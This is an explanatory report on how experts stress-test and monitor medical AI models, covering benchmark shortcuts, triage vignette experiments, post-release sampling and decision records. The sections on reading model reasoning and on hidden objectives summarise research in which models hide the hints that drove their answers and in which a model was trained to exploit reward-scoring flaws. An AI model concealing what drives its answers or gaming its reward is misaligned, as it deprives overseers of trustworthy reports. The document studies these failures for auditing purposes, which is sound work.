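Newer models have since replaced most of these six, but the problem has persisted. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without any images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

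That figure makes the problem look larger than it is, because guessing also produces correct answers. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that was right 70% of the time with images and tossed a coin without them would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate g from the accuracy without images, a₀, and with images, a₁:

share kept = (a₀ − g) / (a₁ − g).

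On a benchmark of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with images and 43.9% without. Without images, it kept 67% of its accuracy and 52% of its advantage over the 20% expected from guessing, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding.

In tests with the images removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks examined when testers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. A developer who screens questions by asking a model to guess could therefore underestimate how many it can answer without the image.

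Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the large multimodal models tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could not have used the X-rays, so the questions must contain strong cues to the answers. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model got 55.3% of 2,548 questions right. Only three multimodal systems did better, scoring 58.2% to 68.8%.

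Asadi and colleagues tried to remove questions that models can answer without the image. From three benchmarks, they discarded every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without it, which left about a quarter of the questions. This procedure probably discards many sound questions, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions. It also distorts the scores. GPT-5.1's score on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance, because the procedure had removed every question that the model could get right from text or by luck. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used to make them.

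### Clues in the answer options

Changing a single cue is more informative than removing the whole image. In multiple-choice exams, the longest option is often the right one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested whether models exploit this in medical questions with images. They found 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They then used GPT-5.4 to edit the options, narrowing the gap without changing the correct answer, and had 17 model configurations answer both versions 20 times.

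Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points after the edits. The edits might have made the questions harder, so the team checked which wrong answers the models chose. The models chose the edited options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. That fits a preference for long, specific options, although the edits may also have made some wrong options more medically plausible.

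This test needs experts because an edit to a medical question can accidentally change its correct answer. In a sample of 150 edits to answer options, reviewers judged 142 to be medically valid. Without this check, a drop in accuracy could have meant that the models were right and the answer key was wrong.

### Changing one fact about the patient

The same approach can reveal whether a model's advice depends on facts that should not matter. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. Days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on triage, or how soon a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions covering 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as laboratory results. The tool had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a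 doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

Each vignette came in 16 versions, which combined four factors with two settings each:

- The patient was Black, or the vignette did not mention race.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- The vignette did or did not include a remark, such as family or friends playing down the symptoms.
- The patient did or did not face an obstacle to getting care.

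That makes 60 × 16 = 960 responses. Each version with the remark has a match that is identical except that it lacks the remark, so a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the remark.

Physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable in half of the vignettes. In these vignettes, the tool's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of the remark in clear-cut urgent cases. They also found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but the estimates were imprecise. In clear-cut urgent cases, the data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of being assigned too little urgency.

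A single pair of vignettes can suggest too simple a rule for when a model fails. In one scenario, a patient described suicidal thoughts and a specific method. The tool showed a message about crisis help in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. Irrelevant test results seemed to have suppressed the message. The team then added five scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In four, the message never appeared, and in the fifth it appeared more often with test results (16 of 16) than without (7 of 16). The tool was clearly unreliable, but test results did not consistently suppress the message.

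The most widely reported result was that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of responses to emergencies. This figure comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the published peer review, one reviewer objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations barely affect the output. Meanwhile, the team had added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the tool's triage was correct in all 128 responses.

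### When the answer format changes the result

Every version of the test shared one feature that the researchers had not varied: the tool had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had the vignettes rewritten in a patient's own words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. For the four emergency vignettes behind the 52% figure, the results were:

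| Wording and answer format | Responses rated as too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% |
| Patient's words, free answer | 50.0% |
| Patient's words, answer by letter | 20.8% |

For every error in the third row, the graders had placed the answer in the 24–48 hour category. Many of these answers advised same-day care and told the patient to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free answers to the patient-style messages included such conditions. A one-letter grade leaves out part of that advice.

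The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in 25 of 25 when it answered freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so these results do not rule out faults in it. Each format also produced new answers, so the differences between formats reflect changes in both the advice and how graders scored it. Still, a reviewer who tests only one format could mistake an effect of that format for a property of the model, or miss a real fault.

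### Reading the model's reasons

A doctor can sometimes identify the faulty step by reading the model's explanation. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but downplayed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A cue that influenced the answer but does not appear in the explanation is much harder to find.

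In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An expert who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

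The team also trained a model in artificial settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward, much like the planted cues in image classifiers. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more or less often.

Newer models can still produce reasoning that looks sound but has no basis in the evidence. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of imaginary medical images often included serious conditions such as melanoma. The written reasoning looked no different from reasoning about a real image.

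A doctor could catch some of this by comparing the description with the image. The Microsoft team found errors that way, including correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. But a model that ignored the image could still produce a matching description by listing features typical of the disease. This also limits what anyone can later prove from a stored copy of the reasoning.

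A model does not necessarily rely on every cue it mentions. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 medical images and compared models' answers before and after. Some models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Among all cases in which its reasoning used a mark, whether or not its original answer was correct, removing the mark turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 14.3%.

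That percentage measures reliance only indirectly, because a model may use an arrow when one is present and find the disease another way when it is absent, and because answers can vary between runs by chance. The comparison still provides evidence that the explanation alone cannot. Wang and colleagues also point out that an arrow may be a legitimate aid in a clinic but a shortcut in a test of whether a model can find a lesion unaided.

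### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors may do better when they have access to more than the model's answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the software that scores answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this aim.

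Three of the four teams found it. They had access to the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included searching that data, analysing internal activations and probing the model with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck.

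The auditors were AI researchers looking for a planted aim, so the result does not show how well physicians would find an unplanned medical shortcut. Still, a hospital that rents a model from a developer is usually in the fourth team's position. Its doctors can test the model's behaviour but cannot search the training data for the source of a suspicious pattern.

### How far physicians agree

Stress tests with written answers need someone to decide which answers are good. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations created with the help of 262 physicians, and it scores answers against lists of specific criteria. Splitting a judgment into criteria makes grading more consistent only if physicians agree on the criteria and on whether an answer meets them.

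How much experts agree depends on what they are asked to rate. In the Microsoft study, three clinicians rated each benchmark on each scale. Their agreement was 0.90 on whether the text alone was enough to answer and 0.67 on how much visual detail the questions required, measured with a multi-rater version of the chance-corrected kappa used in the skin audit.

Three physicians on the research team independently chose the correct triage levels for the ChatGPT Health vignettes, with a kappa of 0.90. Using the same compiled guidelines probably helped them agree. There was more disagreement when Fraile Navarro and colleagues had another physician examine free-text answers from the newer models they tested. They followed up 15 answers that this physician had labeled outside the accepted range or differently from both AI graders. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one AI grader about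 what the answer recommended, but the physician's own view of the right advice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the share would be higher in an ordinary sample.

The benchmark labeled the asthma case as requiring the emergency department, but the physician disagreed. Excluding the asthma responses would lower ChatGPT Health's emergency error rate from 52% to 16% (5 of 32). The label is well supported for the version with measurements, since the raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and poor airflow together suggest that the patient's breathing is starting to fail. The physician's objection is more persuasive for the version without measurements, which kept the same label although the patient's description contained none of those findings.

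AI graders can extend physicians' judgments to more answers, but raw agreement overstates their reliability when most cases have the same label. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether distracting text had contributed to a model's errors, and three medical experts reviewed 100 of its judgments. Agreement was 92%, but kappa was only 0.70. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 73% here because the text had played no part in most of the errors.

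## Reviewing decisions after release, and how much experts can cover

Once a model is in use, it often makes decisions faster than experts can check them. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 imaging models that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, built for its own radiology practice and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. If each check took two minutes, reviewing every result would take over 330 hours a week, so someone has to decide which results experts see.

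### Ways of choosing decisions

A random sample shows how common a problem is, because every decision has the same chance of selection. It works poorly for rare problems and rarely used models. At the Mayo Clinic, a model that measures body composition accounts for about 78% of all model runs. A random sample of 200 results would contain about 156 from that model and probably none from a carotid artery model that runs four times a week.

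Reviewers can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of cases from each model, scanner, clinic or patient group. Sampling by subgroup also helps because average performance can hide a decline in one group, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of patients and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points. But someone has to think of the right subgroup, and the hospital must have recorded who belongs to it.

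Overrides take little extra work to collect because an expert has already looked at the case and disagreed with the model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which doctors can rate any output, and a negative rating opens a fixed questionnaire about the reason. But a shortcut that misleads the user produces no override, and many hospitals don't record overrides. At the Mayo Clinic, radiologists formally accept, reject or send back the output of four models, and specialists correct the output of four more. Staff review the output of the other nine without formally recording their response.

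Comparing the model's output with a later diagnosis can catch errors that nobody noticed at the time. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method they described was comparing AI results with radiology reports by hand. A report is an imperfect check if the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing it. If the model and the doctor both miss a disease, the correct diagnosis may come months later at another hospital or not at all.

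Complaints and error reports can reveal facts that were never in the model's input. But a patient who didn't get extra help may not know that a program was involved. The radiologists also told Chow and colleagues that it was hard to get users to record errors consistently because it adds to their work. In Dutch interviews that Mingels (2026) reanalysed, clinicians also reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors.

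Hospitals can combine these methods if they record how they chose each case. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are overrides. It reviews all 500 overrides and 95 of the other 9,500 decisions, or 1%. Reviewers find 20 model errors among the overrides and 2 among the rest. Each of those 2 errors represents 100, so the estimated total is 20 + 200 = 220 errors, or 2.2%. Pooling the samples without weighting them would give 22 out of 595, or 3.7%, and would hide that most of the errors are probably in decisions nobody overrode. The estimate is very rough, however, because 200 of the 220 errors are extrapolated from two cases.

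### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided rare evidence of how people respond to wrong scores in a live system. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the system flags the call for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

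The county later found that some inputs had been wrong, often because a database query returned zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. Most scores were the same or close, but some calls had been flagged by mistake and others should have been flagged but weren't.

Workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. So when workers departed from the score, their decisions reflected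 real differences between families.

The workers did not necessarily recognise the scores as wrong. They could see the content of the call and the correct records, and would have reached many of the same decisions without the score. Among calls that deserved a flag, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, so they did not ignore the score entirely. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report that any worker noticed the underlying fault, and they suggest that workers might have detected it if the system had displayed its inputs.

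Overrides would also have been a poor way to find the mistaken flags. Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, so mistaken flags were only about 1.3 times as common among overrides as among all flags. A reviewer who read only overrides would have missed more than half of the mistaken flags.

The setting was more favourable than many others because the workers had learned to do the job without a score and their other information was independent of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. A shortcut may also be harder to notice than a wrong input, because a worker can look up a family's history and see that it isn't zero, but a radiologist can't look up what a model used in an X-ray.

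### How many hospitals check their models

According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of US hospitals that use predictive models said they evaluated all or most of them for accuracy in 2024, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share evaluating them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% said they evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use.

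These are hospitals' own answers to a broad survey. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents indicated what proportion of their models the hospital had evaluated with local data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. A hospital could truthfully report monitoring if a specialist read 2,000 cases, or if an analyst looked at a monthly accuracy figure. The accuracy figure would not reveal a shortcut like the chest drain.

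Other figures suggest that close monitoring is less common. In a 2022 survey cited by Chow and colleagues, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

The Mayo Clinic's programme shows that well-organised monitoring tends to find technical and usage problems. Staff get automatic alerts about technical failures, check usage every week and review each model every year. They noticed that two models had stopped running, one because technologists had changed the description attached to a type of scan. They also found that a sudden rise in recorded responses to another model came from one new user clicking on the wrong results. None of these useful discoveries concerned a shortcut. Many of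 the clinic's models outline organs or clean up images, so a specialist can often see an error directly. But a diagnostic model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason would cause no technical failure and no drop in usage.

### When acting on a prediction erases the outcome

Even an accurate record of what happened to each patient can mislead a reviewer. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays normal, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

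Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors give all 100 flagged patients the extra treatment and prevent 40 of the 60 deteriorations.

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Doctors treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
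| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations with a warning | 75% | 50% |

The model is the same in both columns, but a hospital that looked only at the second column might switch the model off. An expert who reviewed the 80 apparent false alarms would spend half the time on patients whom the warning had helped, and could easily mistake sound evidence for a shortcut.

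Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If D is the bad outcome and A a warning, the share of warnings that would have been correct without the model's influence is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A),

where CE is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. In the example, the model prevented 40 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, so CE = −0.04. A tenth of patients received a warning, so the formula gives 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.60, the original value.

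The hospital can't observe CE in practice, so it has to estimate it from how many more patients received the treatment after the model was introduced and how well the treatment works. In simulations, the method recovered the model's true performance, while the uncorrected share of correct warnings was off by about 65% when the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points. But the method requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and it assumes that the model affects doctors only through yes-or-no warnings. It also works only for models that make a single prediction per patient or hospital stay.

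A more direct solution is to hide the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. This gives a clean comparison, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put those patients at risk once doctors depend on the model. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that regulation or clinical practice can rule it out.

Acting on predictions can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy near the end of life. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients it would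 have helped no longer get it.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. When all of them receive treatment, 70 with slow tumours and 50 with fast tumours survive six months. Under the new policy, 70 and 30 survive. Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because tumour speed now predicts survival better. A reviewer would therefore need to know who received treatment as well as who survived, and to judge each prediction on the evidence available when the model made it.

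### How many cases experts would have to read

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from a hospital. Suppose a shortcut affects a share p of decisions, and an expert who reads an affected case recognises the problem with probability q. The chance that n randomly chosen cases all fail to reveal it is (1 − pq)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of recognising at least one affected case, the expert has to read

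n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pq).

| Share affected (p) | Chance of recognition (q) | Cases to read | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 598 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 1,996 | 67 |
| 5% | 30% | 199 | 7 |

The last row assumes targeted sampling that makes affected cases ten times as common. If reviewers already suspect that a model for collapsed lungs relies on chest drains, they can select patients without drains and may exceed that tenfold increase. Without a specific suspicion, targeting helps much less. If affected cases were only as concentrated among overrides as mistaken flags were in Allegheny County, the 1,996 cases would fall to about 1,580.

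One recognised case is also rarely enough to identify a shortcut, since any model makes occasional odd errors. The expert would have to read about 4,200 decisions to have a 95% chance of recognising three cases at p = 0.5% and q = 30%.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the hours spent on review. Among 10,000 reviewed decisions, 50 would be affected and the expert would recognise 15. If the expert also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, that adds about 498 false alarms. Only 15 of the 513 flagged cases, or about 3%, would be real, and the expert couldn't tell which ones by looking at individual cases.

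Sorting the flags by scanner, clinic or patient group can help show where the affected decisions came from. Suppose all 50 came from one scanner, which took 500 of the 10,000 images. If that scanner were no different from the others, the expert would flag about 25 of its images. Instead, the expert would flag 37 or 38, of which 15 would be real cases and 22 or 23 would be false alarms. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance for one scanner, but it would probably appear somewhere if someone compared hundreds of scanners, clinics and patient groups, so it would need to be confirmed on new cases.

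Having experts read every decision would not solve this problem. At two minutes each, 100,000 decisions would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. Under the same assumptions, the experts would recognise 150 of the 500 affected decisions and raise almost 5,000 false alarms.

### Problems that more hours do not solve

If the expert cannot see the cue, q is zero and no sample is large enough. A patient's race in an X-ray may be such a cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from sources they had not trained on. A model that used age, sex, disease and body size instead of the image reached about 0.65.

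The researchers could not locate the information in the images. Removing any one of nine squares of the image made little difference. The networks even did well on heavily filtered images. An earlier version of the study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, *Reading Race*, 2021) reports that the team's own radiologists could not tell these images were X-rays. Asking an expert to look longer or at a better saliency map would therefore be unlikely to help.

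A network's ability to recognise race doesn't prove that diagnostic models use race. Banerjee and colleagues found somewhat more direct evidence by taking a model trained to detect disease, freezing its internal layers and training only a new output layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the disease model had encoded information about race without being trained to, though it may not have used that information. The result may also vary between datasets. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays in which the AUC for race was only 0.66.

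Hospitals can still look for harm by comparing error rates between groups of patients, which doesn't require anyone to see the cue. They need reliable diagnoses and a record of each patient's race, but the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues said demographic data were often incomplete. A difference in error rates also wouldn't show whether the model used race, the scanner or something else.

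Experts may also share the habits that shaped the training labels. Suppose doctors at a hospital tend to overlook a heart condition in women, and a model learns from their diagnoses. The model will overlook it too, and those doctors will mostly agree with its decisions when they review them. Comparing the model with their later diagnoses won't reveal the problem either. The sepsis alert had a related weakness, since its inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how such a habit can perpetuate itself. If a group of patients has received poor care, an accurate model predicts poor outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold effective treatment because it seems futile. An outside reviewer, or a test that doesn't depend on the doctors' judgment, would be more likely to expose the problem than further review by the same doctors.

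Additional reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error. Physicians grading language models often agreed on clear questions but less on free-text advice, and the same seems to apply to live consultations. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which software flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags mattered. The software's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgment the researchers took as correct. In the arithmetic above, q and the false-alarm rate would differ between reviewers.

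Reviews also go out of date. If a developer updates the model every month, a hospital that needs 1,996 cases to check each version has to spend about 800 hours a year on that model alone. It can rerun old cases through the new version, which shows whether known faults have returned, but a new shortcut may depend on something those cases don't contain. The model's surroundings can change too, for instance when the hospital buys a scanner. Dolin and colleagues recommend a formal test of whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount τ since release:

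M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is the performance before release and M₁ the performance now. The test limits how often chance fluctuations cause an alarm. But M₁ requires correct answers for recent cases, which are scarce, and a new shortcut may leave it unchanged.

### Letting software choose the cases

Software can read every decision and send experts the ones that look suspicious. For example, a language model can extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compare them with the imaging model's output. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system in which hospital staff investigate the mismatches and feed confirmed results back into monitoring.

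*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) suggests that such mismatches can be worth an expert's time, although it tested a research collection rather than live decisions. GPT-5.4 labelled 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities each. Its labels agreed with the existing ones 96.4% of the time, leaving almost 16,000 disagreements. Radiologists examined 97 of these and judged GPT-5.4's label correct in 72. At that rate, an expert reviewing a mismatch would find a mistake in the existing label about three times out of four, compared with 3% of the time in the earlier example. But comparing labels cannot reveal cases in which both were wrong, or in which the radiologist's report was.

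Extraction errors can also make a good model look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines this problem in simulations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the imaging model classifies every patient correctly. The language model finds all 50 in the reports but also mislabels 2% of the 950 healthy patients, or 19 people, as ill. The imaging model then seems to have found only 50 of 69 cases, or 72%. This effect is larger for rarer diseases.

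Hospitals increasingly use AI judges to grade written output such as consultation notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's system alone drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians could check. But the judges systematically miss some errors. Across eight designs, they were good at detecting facts that researchers had added to a note or altered, but little better than chance at detecting missing facts. In an evaluation of advice about children's health, judges told to pass or fail each answer passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

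High agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with clinicians on 95 but misses every unsafe note. A second judge that catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly rejects five safe ones also agrees on 95. The second judge is clearly better for choosing which cases experts see.

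Small changes to a judge can also have large effects. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. In the evaluation of children's health advice, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the physicians. Judges with a shared blind spot can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

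Software can also check whether there is enough evidence for the model's answer, accept the answer if there is and send the case to a clinician if there isn't. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tests such a system on past cases. It cautions that a hospital cannot simply adopt another hospital's threshold, and that certification before release does not replace monitoring for errors afterwards. Checking the amount of evidence may also miss a shortcut, because a model can ignore plenty of sound evidence and rely on a spurious cue.

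Experts therefore also need to review a random sample of the cases that the software did not flag. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this, and advise hiding the software's verdict from the reviewers because it might influence them, as it did the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. If reviewers who recognise every problem find none in 300 unflagged cases, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged cases have a problem. If they recognise only 30% of problems, that limit rises to about 3.3%, or 3,300 in every 100,000 unflagged cases.

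## What decision records contain and what they make possible

Sampling live decisions, comparing groups of patients and rerunning old cases all depend on what an organisation stored when it made each decision. A hospital that kept only a model's yes-or-no answers cannot find out later what input the model received or what the doctor saw.

### The fields of a useful record

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) advise organisations to record what actually happens when people use a model, because day-to-day practice often differs from the manual. They mention inputs, outputs, versions, times, what the user saw and what followed from the decision, but leave the exact list to each organisation. A record meant for finding shortcuts could contain these fields:

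| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input, exactly as the model received it | Was the information correct, and would the output change if one item changed? |
| Source of the input, such as the scanner, clinic or form | Do the errors come from one place? |
| Version of the model and of the software that prepares its input | Can anyone reproduce the output, and did a problem begin with an update? |
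| Score, threshold and recommendation | How close was the decision? |
| What the user saw, including any explanation | Could the user have noticed a problem? |
| The user's own judgment before seeing the output | Did the output change the user's mind? |
| Final action, time taken and the user's role | Did the user override the model, and how long did they spend on the case? |
| Reason given | What did the expert think was wrong? |
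| Later outcome and any treatment | Was the decision right, or did acting on it change the result? |
| How reviewers chose the case | How many other decisions does this one represent? |

The record needs a copy of the model's input rather than a link to the person's file, because the file may differ from what the model received. In Allegheny County, the child-welfare model sometimes received a zero when a link to the family's file would have shown their correct history.

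Asking users for their own judgment before showing them the model's output takes extra time, so an organisation might do it only for a sample of cases. Without that initial judgment, a reviewer cannot tell whether a doctor agreed with the model or deferred to it.

### A loan model and its overrides

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends refusal at 20% or above. A loan officer makes the final decision. Applicants prove their income by linking their bank account or by uploading a photo of a payslip. The eight records below are invented, and the last column comes from a later test.

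| Case | Proof of income | Risk | Model recommends | Officer decides | Officer's reason for overriding | Risk with the other proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo | 24% | Refuse | Approve | Income is sufficient | 13% |
| 2 | Bank link | 31% | Refuse | Refuse | – | 49% |
| 3 | Photo | 22% | Refuse | Approve | Income is sufficient | 12% |
| 4 | Bank link | 23% | Refuse | Approve | Old debt now repaid | 39% |
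| 5 | Photo | 26% | Refuse | Refuse | – | 14% |
| 6 | Photo | 23% | Refuse | Approve | Income is sufficient | 12% |
| 7 | Bank link | 12% | Approve | Approve | – | 22% |
| 8 | Bank link | 8% | Approve | Refuse | Possible fraud | 15% |

Each override looks ordinary on its own. In cases 1, 3 and 6, the risk was slightly above the limit, the officer thought the income was good enough, and nobody mentioned the photo. A reviewer has to group the five overrides by reason to see that all three applicants with "sufficient" income had uploaded a photo.

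That pattern is weak evidence by itself. The model recommended refusing six applicants, four of whom had uploaded photos, so three of the six picked at random would all have photos one time in five.

The reviewer therefore takes each stored input, changes only the proof of income and runs the same version of the model again. The predicted risk for all four applicants who used a photo drops below 20%. Case 7's risk rises above the limit when its proof of income is changed to a photo. A photo roughly doubles the model's predicted odds of default.

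The rerun also shows that the applicant in case 5 was probably refused a loan because of a photo. A review of overrides would have missed this case because the officer accepted the refusal.

This test works only if the changed records are realistic. Applicants who link a bank account may also supply an average balance, which applicants who submit a photo leave blank. Changing only the proof of income could then create a combination the model never saw in training, much like the leaves researchers placed on a uniform background. The reviewer would need to change the related fields together or compare real applicants who are otherwise similar. An X-ray may have no field to change, so someone would have to edit the image.

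### Records of decisions and documents about the model

The rerun establishes that the photo affects the score. To judge whether it should, a credit analyst also needs to know where that link came from.

Documents about the model may explain why a cue predicts the outcome. A dataset sheet describes the data's purpose, collection, contents and processing. In the loan example, it might reveal that the lender had accepted photos only during a campaign aimed at people other banks had refused. Those borrowers defaulted more often, so the photo predicted default in the training data. A change log might show that a new phone app has since made photos the usual choice for everyone. The photo has then probably stopped predicting default, and it is a spurious cue.

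A model card summarises a finished model. Cobbe and colleagues list its nine parts, which include the intended use, performance measures, training data, results for different groups and known caveats. A card for the loan model might report accuracy by age and sex but not by proof of income, if nobody thought to break the results down that way.

A review needs both the documents, which describe what developers knew and intended, and the decision records, which show what the model did to particular people. An analyst who had only the documents might suspect the photos but could not tell how many applicants they affected. The records would let the analyst count those applicants, but without the documents the analyst might reasonably think that photo users are riskier.

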